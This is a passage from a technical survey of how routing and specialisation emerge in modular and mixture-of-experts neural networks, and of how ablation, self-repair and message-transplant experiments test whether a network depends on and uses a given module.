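Lopsided gates also weaken the signal. If A's gate has reached 0.99 and B is right, the derivative is only about 0.04, although the error is nearly twice as large as with equal gates. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that when a suppressed module has a steady advantage over one other, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting gate. A module with a gate of 0.001 therefore takes about ten times as long to recover as one with a gate of 0.01. An early fixed preference can delay routing for a long time, even if the data meet every other condition.

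### Rare cases and easy cues

Suppose the router computes A's lead in score by adding a constant, a weight times a noise cue, and a weight times the tag. Both cues are positive when they point to the picture and negative when they point to the sound. The noise cue is always right and the tag is right 95% of the time. As before, the picture is intact in 80% of clips. Starting from equal gates, with a learning rate of 1, the first averaged step of training has these effects:

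| Part of the router | Change in weight | Effect on A's lead, picture intact | Effect on A's lead, sound intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Clear noise cue (±1) | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Faint noise cue (±0.3) | 0.075 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Tag (±1), when right | 0.225 | +0.225 | −0.225 |

With a clear noise cue and no tag, A's lead rises by 0.40 when the picture is intact and falls by 0.10 when the sound is intact. Both changes are in the right direction, and their sizes are proportional to the 80/20 split. If the sound were intact in only 1% of clips, A's lead on those clips would fall by 0.005.

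When the noise cue is faint, the constant outweighs it. A's lead then rises by about 0.13 even on clips where B is right, so the router first learns a fixed preference for A.

The tag has ten times the effect of the faint noise cue. Once the router follows the tag, only the 2.5% of clips where the modules disagree and the tag is wrong still push it toward the noise cue instead. If the tag had been right only half the time in training, its weight would not have changed in the first step.

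More examples of the rare case don't always lead to more routing. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) models a gate that selects between a predictor stored in a model's parameters and one that uses the examples in its prompt. The gate favours the stored predictor where training data are plentiful, and the prompt-based one where data are scarce but the prompt helps. With longer training on the scarce kind of data, the stored predictor improves and the gate moves back to it. A module in a composed network could similarly lose its advantage on rare inputs as another module learns to handle them.

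Training must also penalise using the wrong source. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how language models label a new sentence from labelled examples in the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers copy the labels of examples from the same class, and a separate signal, which registers whether any label has appeared twice, gates this copying. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, it developed the same parts, but the gate appeared only when training penalised retrieval.

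### The neural race

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives a theory of how pathways in a gated network compete during training. The networks are linear except for gates, which turn connections on or off for each example. In the main setting, a network receives several types of input and produces several types of output, and each pairing of an input type with an output type is a task.

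With 10 kinds of input and 10 kinds of output, there are 100 tasks. The network could use a separate hidden pathway for each task or one shared pathway for all of them. Every task trains the hidden weights of a shared pathway, so if P tasks share it, those weights learn at a rate proportional to P, while its outer weights learn at a rate proportional to √P. When all 100 tasks share a pathway, its hidden weights learn 100 times faster and its outer weights 10 times faster than those of a separate pathway. When shared and separate pathways exist in the same network, the shared one removes most of the error before the others have learned much.

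Sharing also lets the network handle pairings it has never seen, provided it trains on enough of the others. In simulations, shared pathways dominated reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairings. A similar threshold appeared with transformed versions of two standard image collections, one with 1,600 tasks and the other with 10,000. The starting weights also had to be small, since networks that started with large weights learned the trained pairings but failed on the others.

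In this theory, the researchers specify the gates for every example and treat them as part of the dataset. The theory therefore predicts which available gating pattern will dominate, but not how a router would learn the cue for that pattern. A later paper, *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), argues that part of an ordinary two-layer linear network could act as gates if its layers were wide enough. The argument covers what such a network can represent, but not whether training would make it act this way.

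The race between modules to learn may still help explain why networks often route less than they should. A general-purpose module learns from every input, while a specialist learns only from its own share of them. In the tasks of Saxe and colleagues, sharing was the right solution because every pairing used the same underlying mapping. If two kinds of input need different mappings, a simple shared module can't remove all the error, and the remaining error can train specialists.

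### When selection emerges

Attention resembles routing between positions in a sequence, with the attention weights as gates. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small model that has to find one relevant position among T. Each position holds a random vector of dimension d, and the correct answer is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has one trained attention score per position and a matrix of output weights.

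1. At first, attention is uniform and the output weights are uninformative, so moving attention between positions would not improve the answer.
2. The output weights learn slowly, because the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of their input.
3. As they begin to match the correct function, attending more to the relevant position reduces the error. More attention then speeds up the output weights in turn, and the loss drops suddenly.

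Apart from a logarithmic factor, the initial wait is proportional to T · √d, so doubling the number of positions T about doubles the wait. Repeating the relevant vector B times within a sequence divides the wait by about B. If one particular vector is at the relevant position in a fraction p of all sequences, the wait is divided by about √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With d = 64 and p = 0.25, this cuts the wait by about half.

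The relevant position never changes in this model, so the model learns a fixed preference. The researchers also trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a version in which the position varied and a marker identified it, which requires input-dependent selection. Selection again emerged suddenly, and repetition again made it emerge sooner, though the time it took depended somewhat differently on T and d.

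In a third task, the network read a list of paired symbols and then had to recall the partner of one symbol. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast.

Too much repetition, however, led the networks to strategies that failed on lists without it. Repetition makes it possible, for instance, to answer with the most frequent partner, which works whenever the queried symbol appears at least twice. Adding repetition can therefore make networks learn selection earlier but also introduce an easier cue.

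### Attention can lag behind the output layer

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested whether the output layer has to learn first. In their main task, the network must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, and it has to discover which symbol from labelled strings. The ideal solution puts all attention on that symbol and gives it a large output weight. They proved that, with a single attention head, training only the attention or only the output layer fails for at least one choice of symbol. Taking one attention step and then training the output layer also fails. Taking one output step, then one large attention step, and then training the output layer further succeeds for every symbol.

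They compared these orders on other tasks, including whether a string contains either of two symbols ("or") or both ("and"), whether it starts and ends with the same symbol, and which token follows a given one earlier in the text. Average test accuracy was as follows:

| Training order | One symbol | Or | And | Same ends | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
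| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exception is the "and" task, where training attention alone works about as well as the three-stage order. That task used four attention heads, and the researchers suggest that the random initial output weights of some heads already distinguished a target symbol. When they trained both layers together, the output weights changed first in every task, although their lead was brief in the same-ends task.

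The calculation on the video clips left out this stage because its modules already sent finished answers. When modules send vectors that the output module can't yet interpret, the difference between the vectors is of little use for identifying which module is informed.

### Synthetic rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created an early test in which the correct routing is known. In its simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x_1 and x_2, and a label c that names one of R rules. The target is

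α_c · x_1 + β_c · x_2

so each rule is a different weighted sum. The networks have as many modules as there are rules, and perfect routing uses a different module for each. These data meet most of the conditions above very well. The rules are equally common, the label always identifies the right one and is unrelated to the numbers, and every training step uses new examples.

The researchers trained about 20,000 models on between 2 and 32 rules, using only the task loss. They compared a single large network with three modular ones, whose gates depended on the whole input, depended on the label alone, or were set correctly by hand. One measure of specialisation was

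1 − I(module; rule) / log R

which is 0 when the choice of module identifies the rule and 1 when it provides no information about it. They measured collapse as 1 minus R times the share of the least-used module, which is 1 if some module is never used.

Networks with the correct gates performed best in most comparisons. Networks with learned gates usually beat the single network, but often only slightly, and they fell well short of perfect specialisation. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules increased. Computing the gates from the label alone helped a little, so including the two numbers in the gates' input caused only a small part of the problem.

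This is good evidence that a perfect cue in balanced data doesn't guarantee good routing, but the training settings were not tuned for each model. Each module also received the rule label, so a single module could learn several rules. If all the modules can apply the same rules, their outputs may never differ enough to train the gates.

### Eight languages and a reference router

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) used real text instead. They trained small language models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, which mostly use different scripts. The models had one layer of 32 experts and ran four for each token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts of its own.

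The reference router assigns a language's tokens to its four experts only when the token clearly indicates the language. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so a learned router handles those. Assigning about half of the tokens by language worked best, with a lower loss than every learned router in the study, while assigning all of them by language performed worst. Knowing a document's language is therefore not enough to choose the right expert for every token in it.

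The researchers measured specialisation using what they call routing purity, the share of each expert's language-specific tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over the experts. It is 1 if every expert handles only one language, and 1/8 if every expert handles all eight equally. A second measure, utilisation, is highest when all experts get the same number of tokens.

The experiments covered 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope (the number of sequences over which the method balances module use). None of the methods used language labels. Weaker balancing increased purity but reduced utilisation, so the main loss must have produced the division by language, and balancing within a single sequence worked against it. Balancing over more sequences allowed both high purity and high utilisation. Scope mattered much more than the choice of method.

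Across the 98 models, a combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the loss, so models that specialised while using all their experts usually predicted text better. When the same configurations were trained on Dolma3, an ordinary mixture of training text, the original scores had a correlation of only −0.28 with the new loss. Scope still mattered in larger, 9.6-billion-parameter models trained on Dolma3, where balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 gave a lower loss at the same utilisation. The gains were largest on specialised text such as mathematics.

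### Experts of different sizes

In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 82 short tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Each of the three layers had a small recurrent network, a larger one and a connection that skipped the layer. The researchers expected simple tasks to use smaller experts. For each task, they multiplied each expert's gate by the square of its size and added up the results. They then checked whether 20 separately trained networks agreed on which tasks needed more computation:

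| Training objective | Average correlation between networks |
|---|---|
| Task loss | 0.03 |
| Plus a cost for using larger experts | 0.15 |
| Plus a cost that is lower while performance is poor | 0.71 |
| The same, with random removal of low-weight experts | 0.51 |

The task data alone produced almost no agreement. The added loss term produced much more, but it contains the same weighted sum used to measure agreement, so some improvement was to be expected. There was also no single correct routing. If the larger expert can solve an easy task as well as the smaller one, the task loss favours neither.

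Networks trained on the task loss also depended on experts with tiny gates. Blocking every expert with a gate below 0.025 reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4%. Randomly removing low-weight experts during training made the pathways much more self-contained. Blocking then reduced accuracy only from about 86% to between 74% and 78%, but the starting accuracy was about 12 points lower, which is a substantial loss.

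### Competition between groups of neurons

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* divides a layer into groups of neurons and, without a separate router, keeps only the group that responds most strongly to each image. Its added loss terms favour a single winner for each image and balanced use of the groups.

The paper measures specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and the winning group. On 100 ImageNet classes with four groups, where the maximum is 1.39 nats, the competitive method reached 0.649 nats, compared with 0.036 for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 57.8%, against 58.8% for the ordinary network. A learned router with a balancing loss reached 0.50 nats and 57.6% accuracy. With 16 groups, accuracy was 56.8% for the competitive method and 51.0% for the learned router.

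The added terms clearly changed the routing, but the measure, I(Y; choice), doesn't show that the choices were correct, because it would also be high if a router encoded the answer in its choice. Images from the same broad category, such as dogs, used the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. That pattern suggests a meaningful division, but no independent variable determines which group has the right information.

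A removal test gave mixed support. Removing a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.6 points in the same layer, so the added losses made little difference there. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 points with the added losses and 6.8 without them.

### Whether structured data are enough

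Some theory supports the view that structured data can be enough to produce input-dependent routing. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that once an expert has even a small advantage on a token, a training step raises its score for that token. This feedback can cause routing collapse, but it can also produce specialisation if different experts have the advantage on different inputs. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) analyses clustered data and finds that, after the experts begin to specialise, the router learns with high probability to send each cluster to suitable experts.

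The experiments disagree mainly because only some of them start with modules that contain different information. In the attention tasks, the sources already differ in this way, so choosing the wrong one raises the error. Han and Ghoshdastidar's networks learned these tasks without any added loss term. In the experiments on rules and on experts of different sizes, several modules could learn to do the same work. The data then indicate which inputs belong together, but not which module should handle each group, or even whether different groups should go to different modules.

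Extra pressure seems most useful in this second situation. Balancing keeps all the modules in training, and a penalty or a sharpness term favours one of many solutions that have the same task loss. A network composed of finished modules with different information, such as one for pictures and one for sound, is closer to the attention tasks. Its training data probably matter more, and an added loss would mainly help to keep it from settling early on a fixed preference. The best test is to change only the data, as in the pair of models described under "Testing what a message is used for".

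An added loss can't make up for missing examples, because a router that follows a perfect tag can have gates just as sharp and balanced as one that follows the intact track.

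## Testing dependence by removing a module

The most direct way to test whether a network depends on a module is to remove the module's message and measure how much worse the answers become. Researchers call this ablation. The output module cannot run with part of its input missing, so the experimenter has to replace the message with other numbers or train a new network without the module.

### Four kinds of removal

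- Zero ablation replaces the message with zeros. It tests how the finished network performs when this input is silent.
- Mean ablation uses the message's average over many inputs, and tests what the network loses when the message stops varying.
- Resample ablation uses the message that the same module produced on a random other input. The message is then realistic but usually wrong.
- Retraining leaves the module out and trains the rest again, which tests whether the task needs the module.

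These tests can disagree about the same module. Suppose a network has to estimate a number s, with mean 2 and variance 1. Module A sends s itself, and module B sends a noisy copy that has a correlation of 0.9 with A's message. B's message adds no information to A's, so training gives A all the weight and the network makes no errors. The last column gives the general formula for the rise in squared error when a linear output module is fitted by least squares to two messages, where β is the readout weight on A's message, μ and σ² are that message's mean and variance, and ρ is the correlation between the messages.

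| Removal of A | Squared error in the example | General rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | β²(σ² + μ²) |
| Average | 1 | β²σ² |
| Another input's value | 2 | 2β²σ² |
| Retraining without A | 0.19 | β²σ²(1 − ρ²) |

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves the third formula for linear regression, and similar algebra gives the others.

A network that ignores the input and always answers 2 has an error of 1. Without A's message, the trained network does no better than this, and with zeros or another input's value in its place, it does worse. A is therefore necessary to the trained network. Retraining makes A nearly dispensable, with an error of only 0.19, because B explains 81% of the variance in s.

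Real networks show similar gaps between the effect of removing a module and the effect of retraining without it. The robot model EWAM almost always failed when its developers blocked video in the middle layers, but a version trained without that connection did only modestly worse than the full design. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that the two effects differed by roughly a factor of ten in networks that label sequences. Removing the component also cut a path that other information shared, so the performance loss attributed to the component included the loss of that information.

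*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* includes a case where the accuracy lost to missing information can be calculated. Four small language models had to combine facts from two modules that could communicate only through a shared channel. Setting the channel to zero reduced the models' accuracy from about 98% to between 21% and 27%. A predictor that made the best use of the answering module's own facts would still have been right 46% to 53% of the time. Roughly a third of the drop therefore came from how the models had learned to depend on the channel, and the rest from missing information.

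*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recommends retraining when judging which input features matter, because without it a drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliar input as well as from lost information. But it also notes that the retrained model is not the model under study. Retraining without a module therefore helps someone decide whether to build it, but testing the finished network requires removing the module without retraining.

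### Misleading replacements

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the message's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused when the replacement misleads later layers. In the example above, the error from deletion is 1, and any error beyond that comes from spoofing.

Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant value that does the least damage. In the example this is the average, 2, but in a nonlinear network it can be another value. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage than the best constant. They then tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the average and 18% as much as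 another input's value. Most of the damage that the usual tests measured here was therefore due to spoofing.

Zero is the most arbitrary replacement for a removed module's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with averages instead. Zero is more natural for an expert in a mixture of experts, since most tokens skip that expert anyway.

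The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identifies the parts of a language model that a particular prediction needs. When the researchers removed those parts, replacing them with zeros, averages or values from other inputs gave results within seven points of each other. When they kept only those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with values from other inputs. Most of what such a model computes at a position makes the predicted word less likely, and zeros remove that effect along with everything else.

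### Redundant modules

Removing a module may do no damage even if the module was a cause of the answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle.

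Networks can produce the same result whenever extra evidence stops making a difference. Suppose two modules each add 4 to the score for "yes", and the network turns the score into a probability with the function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The probability is 0.9997 with both modules, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing either module alone lowers it by 0.018, but removing both lowers it by 0.50, about 14 times the sum of the separate effects.

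Mueller recommends removing sets of modules, both adding and removing messages, and using varied data on which redundant modules might behave differently. Five modules form only 31 sets, so a researcher can test them all. With 128 experts there are about 10³⁸ sets, and a search that adds one expert at a time is a more realistic compromise. Mueller also cautions that the effects of several causes in a network often add up, so each one can still be detected, and that nobody had yet demonstrated the two-rocks case in a large language model.

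Adding a message can reveal what removing it hides. In the example with two modules, adding one message when both are missing raises the probability by 0.482, while removing it when both are present lowers the probability by only 0.018. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that these measures are related by

effect of removal = effect of addition + interaction

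The interaction here is −0.464. It measures how much the module's effect depends on the rest of the network.

They applied both measures to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the units that move information between positions in a text. In the name-completion task, one head ranked first by addition but only twelfth by removal. Nine heads help only when other heads are active. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal, but eight ranked lower by addition. A researcher who uses only one measure can miss one of these kinds of head.

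Redundancy may also explain why Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of eight active experts from most of the OLMoE layers they tested with little harm. Two other models in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* had a second route between modules. When the main route was zeroed, one model lost only 22 of 512 answers and the other only 6, although a transplant showed that both were using that route.

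### Later layers that compensate

Removing a module may also change how the rest of the network behaves. Researchers call this self-repair when the change makes up for some of the damage. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define it as the difference between what an attention head adds directly to the score of the right word and how much that score drops when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up 0.3.

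They found self-repair in several families of language models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, which divides the network's combined vector by a measure of its length. Removing a message usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that is left, even if no other module acts as a backup.

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads that mainly supply the right name. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

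The method for finding such backups measures the effect of removing each remaining head, with and without the main heads present, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this recovered the known backups with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the main ones did similar damage but gave a score of only 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The same method would suit a composed network, where a researcher can remove A and check whether B then matters more.

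A different account holds that nothing needs to switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values on a scale λ, where 1 is the natural value, −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a later unit r roughly followed a straight line:

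E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero in 68 of 81 later units and was negative in 52 of those 68. A unit with a negative slope counteracts the main neurons even in the intact network. Weakening the main neurons reduces this counteraction, which a removal test would record as a repair.

The scale also shows that ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron's value to zero, can be arbitrary. Suppose the value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so zero lies at λ = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as a complete swap. Ahmad and colleagues address this by varying the value in steps within its natural range. Their evidence comes mainly from one task and from units they selected for their links to words about truth and falsity. It seems too narrow to overturn Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair probably has several causes.

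Compensation also requires later layers that can respond to the removal. In the audio-visual network of Peng and colleagues, a single linear layer produces the scores directly from the two messages, so no later layers can compensate.

### States that never occurred in training

Any replacement can put a network into a state that never occurred in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong in a small invented network. One of its units receives four numbers, computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, and passes the result on only if it is positive. Inputs of class A produce the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The result is not positive for any of these vectors, so the unit always outputs zero.

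A common intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class-B vector. The first class-B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit's sum is 0.5, and the network's output changes to A. This change comes entirely from a unit that natural inputs never activate, though an experimenter might conclude that the intervention had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A. Removing the third number by setting it to zero would also activate this unit on every class-A input, although that number is always 1 and carries no information about the class.

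A departure from the network's natural states is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the direction of the change. But it can also be harmless in the contexts a researcher tests and still change the answer in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

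Resampling reduces the problem but does not remove it. Each message is natural by itself, but the combination may never have occurred, as when a picture of a dog is paired with the sound of a violin. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging single numbers between natural vectors will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural vectors fill a box aligned with the axes, so that every combination of their values is also natural.

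Their proposed remedy, which applies to interventions that researchers train, adds a loss term that pulls each altered vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended content. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of this loss made the altered vectors more natural without reducing the intervention's accuracy. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Another option is to drop messages at random during training, so that a missing message becomes familiar. But this produces a different network, and in the experiments of Cook and colleagues it lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

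### Specific damage

A drop in accuracy means little if removing anything else of the same size would have caused it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example from experiments that delete part of a message. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from a network's internal vector, and then delete the direction the probe used. Jiang found that a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. The quantity was still there, so a drop in the network's performance, whether large or small, could not show whether the network needed it. Jiang then deleted further directions and compared the damage with that from random deletions of the same number of dimensions. This reversed the conclusion, showing that most of the network's performance on the task depended on parts that had seemed to have no effect.

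Testing dependence on a whole module requires two comparisons. Removing the module should do more damage than removing a random set of the same size (the matched random null), and the damage should fall mainly on the task the module supposedly serves (selectivity). A module that only keeps vectors at their usual length could fail the selectivity test and still be indispensable.

### Six expert families in Command A+

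In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) applied both comparisons to Command A+, a language model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Eight of these experts run for each token, alongside a shared expert that always runs. The researchers recorded which experts the router used on different kinds of text. They then defined six families of 16 experts each, for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning, and wrote down their hypotheses before removing any experts.

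To remove a family, they made its experts unavailable to the router in every layer. The router then chose eight others, and their gates again summed to 1. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

1. The damage to its own subject exceeded the random null, which was the average damage from about ten random sets of 16 experts plus two standard deviations.
2. The largest damage to another subject was at most one third of the damage to its own.

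They applied these conditions to the measured values (the point rule) and, more strictly, to the unfavourable ends of 95% confidence intervals (the interval rule). They measured damage by the share of tasks solved and by the probabilities that the model gave to the text of the problems, the correct solutions and, for languages, ordinary text. The language test used two corpora, FLoRes-200, which is a set of translated passages, and a separate collection of Wikipedia articles.

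The main results use the Wikipedia articles for languages and the correct solutions for the other subjects. Damage is the rise in loss, in nats per token for the languages:

| Family | Damage to own subject | Random null | Largest damage elsewhere | Elsewhere / own | Point rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 24% | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 33% | Pass | Fail |
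| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 59% | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 22% | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 35% | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed both rules. A rise of 1.80 nats means the model typically gave each correct Arabic token about a sixth of its former probability. A control was necessary because removing 16 random experts could nearly halve the original probability, as the null of 0.64 nats shows.

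The result for Spanish depended on the corpus. The Spanish family was selective on the FLoRes-200 passages, but on Wikipedia removing it also damaged Arabic, and it passed the point rule by only 0.002 nats. The Spanish and Arabic families shared only two experts, and the study didn't determine whether those two caused the overlap. When the researchers repeated the test on a version of the model with more precise parameters, Spanish failed by 0.015, while the result for Arabic hardly changed (1.81 against a null of 0.69).

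For mathematics, the result depended on both the metric and the statistical rule. By the probability of correct solutions, the family's ratio of 22% was slightly better than Arabic's, but its confidence intervals were too wide for the stricter rule. By tasks solved, removing the family lowered the mathematics score by 16 points and the general reasoning score by 11, which is far from selective. However, the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop was only four problems.

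Removing the code family did not change the share of 60 programming tasks that the model solved. It did more damage to the model's predictions of the problem texts than removing any other non-language family, raising the loss by 1.29 nats on code and 0.62 on mathematics. Measured by the probability of correct solutions, the removal missed the point rule by only 0.009. The code experts clearly affect how the model processes code, but the test was too small to show whether the model can solve programming tasks equally well without them.

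As a positive control, the researchers ran their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They measured the overlap between two families as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.60 between languages and 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+, it was 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between languages and capabilities, so its routing separated the groups much less. The control shows that the method can detect separation in routing, but not that the removal test would have found modules in Qwen3.

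The study had no negative control, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how common modules are in other models. The description suggests that each family is a set of 16 expert numbers, and that the experts with those numbers were removed in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so the study could have missed a family that used different numbers in different layers. Redundancy could also hide modules. Removing up to 32 of the most widely used experts lowered the general reasoning score by only about 11 points.

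### What a clean result leaves open

The Arabic result shows, about as clearly as a removal test can, that Command A+ needs those 16 experts to predict Arabic text well. It leaves open what they supply, which might be vocabulary, grammar or only a signal that the text is Arabic.

Setting a module's message to zero can show whether the network depends on the message. Replacing it with the module's message from another input, or resampling, can show whether the network uses information in it. In the video network, module B always emits 1, meaning "yes", and the router works out the answer by itself. Setting B's message to zero turns every "yes" into "no" and lowers accuracy from 1.00 to 0.80. Resampling it from another clip changes nothing, because that message is also 1. The network therefore depends on B's message but gets no information about the clip from it. If resampling does lower accuracy,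 the message carries information, but that could be either evidence the output module uses to work out the answer or a finished answer it passes on.

Removing a module doesn't test how the network chooses between modules either. A network that always added its modules' messages with equal weights could also get worse without one of them. The Arabic experts might be just as useful if they ran on every token instead of only when the router selected them.

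## Testing what a message is used for

Removing or resampling a message doesn't show whether the receiving module combines the message with its own information or passes on an answer the message already contains. In November 2026, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu proposed a way to distinguish these cases in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. They transplant a message from another input, chosen so that each way of using the message leads to a different answer.

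### Where is the football?

Suppose one module, the sender, has records of who holds each object, and another, the receiver, has records of where each person is. The receiver must answer "Where is the football?" In the original input, Jeff holds the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital, so the correct answer is "room". In a second input, called the donor, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen, so the correct answer is "kitchen".

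The experimenter runs the network on the original input but replaces the sender's message with the one from the donor. The receiver's records stay the same. The answer now depends on how the receiver uses the message:

| Use of the message | Answer after the transplant |
|---|---|
| The receiver ignores it | Room (X) |
| The receiver relays a finished answer | Kitchen (Y) |
| The receiver combines it with its own records | Hospital (Z) |

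"Hospital" is the correct answer to neither input. To reach it other than by accident, the network has to take Bill from the donor's message and Bill's location from the receiver's own records. If B gives the holder of an object and S gives the location of a person, the three predictions are

X = S_original(B_original(football))

Y = S_donor(B_donor(football))

Z = S_original(B_donor(football))

An ordinary swap uses a donor that differs from the original only in the sender's facts. In the donor, Bill holds the football but is still in the hospital. S_donor is the same as S_original, so Y equals Z, and the answer "hospital" fits relaying and combining equally well.

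### The network and the procedure

He and Wu trained a language model of 6.9 million parameters on questions of this kind. It has four modules. One can read only the records of who holds what, another only the records of who is where, and the other two have no records. For each word of the answer, the modules run for four rounds. In each round, every module writes a message of 640 numbers, and a router weights the messages and adds them up. All the modules receive this sum, the broadcast, in the next round.

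The receiver uses the broadcast to form queries, the vectors that determine which of its own records it reads. The final layer has no direct access to the broadcast, so the sender's facts can reach the answer only through the receiver. The training data contained the final answers but no labels for the person who links the two facts.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of inputs for which X, Y and Z all differ, using only the facts in the records and not the model's outputs.
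2. Run the model on the donor and record the sender's message from the third round.
3. Run the model on the original input and substitute that message, for the first word of the answer only. The receiver can use it in the fourth and last round.
4. Compare the complete answer with X, Y and Z.

The substitution happens after the router has computed its weights for that round, so it changes what the sender contributes but not the gate on the sender's message.

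The researchers tested four models on 512 questions each and kept the questions that the models got wrong:

| Answer | Without the transplant | With the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| X (original) | 2,006 | 15 |
| Y (donor's) | 17 | 20 |
| Z (combined) | 9 (0.4%) | 1,990 (97.2%) |
| Other | 16 | 23 |

Replacing the message with an exact copy of itself changed no answers, and neither did transplanting a message in the last round, whose messages no module receives. In at least 31 of the 58 cases where the model did not answer Z, it made an ordinary mistake, giving the same wrong answer as when it ran normally on an input with the combined facts. Four models with less training answered Z in only 61% to 73% of cases, but they also answered only 64% to 75% of new two-fact questions correctly.

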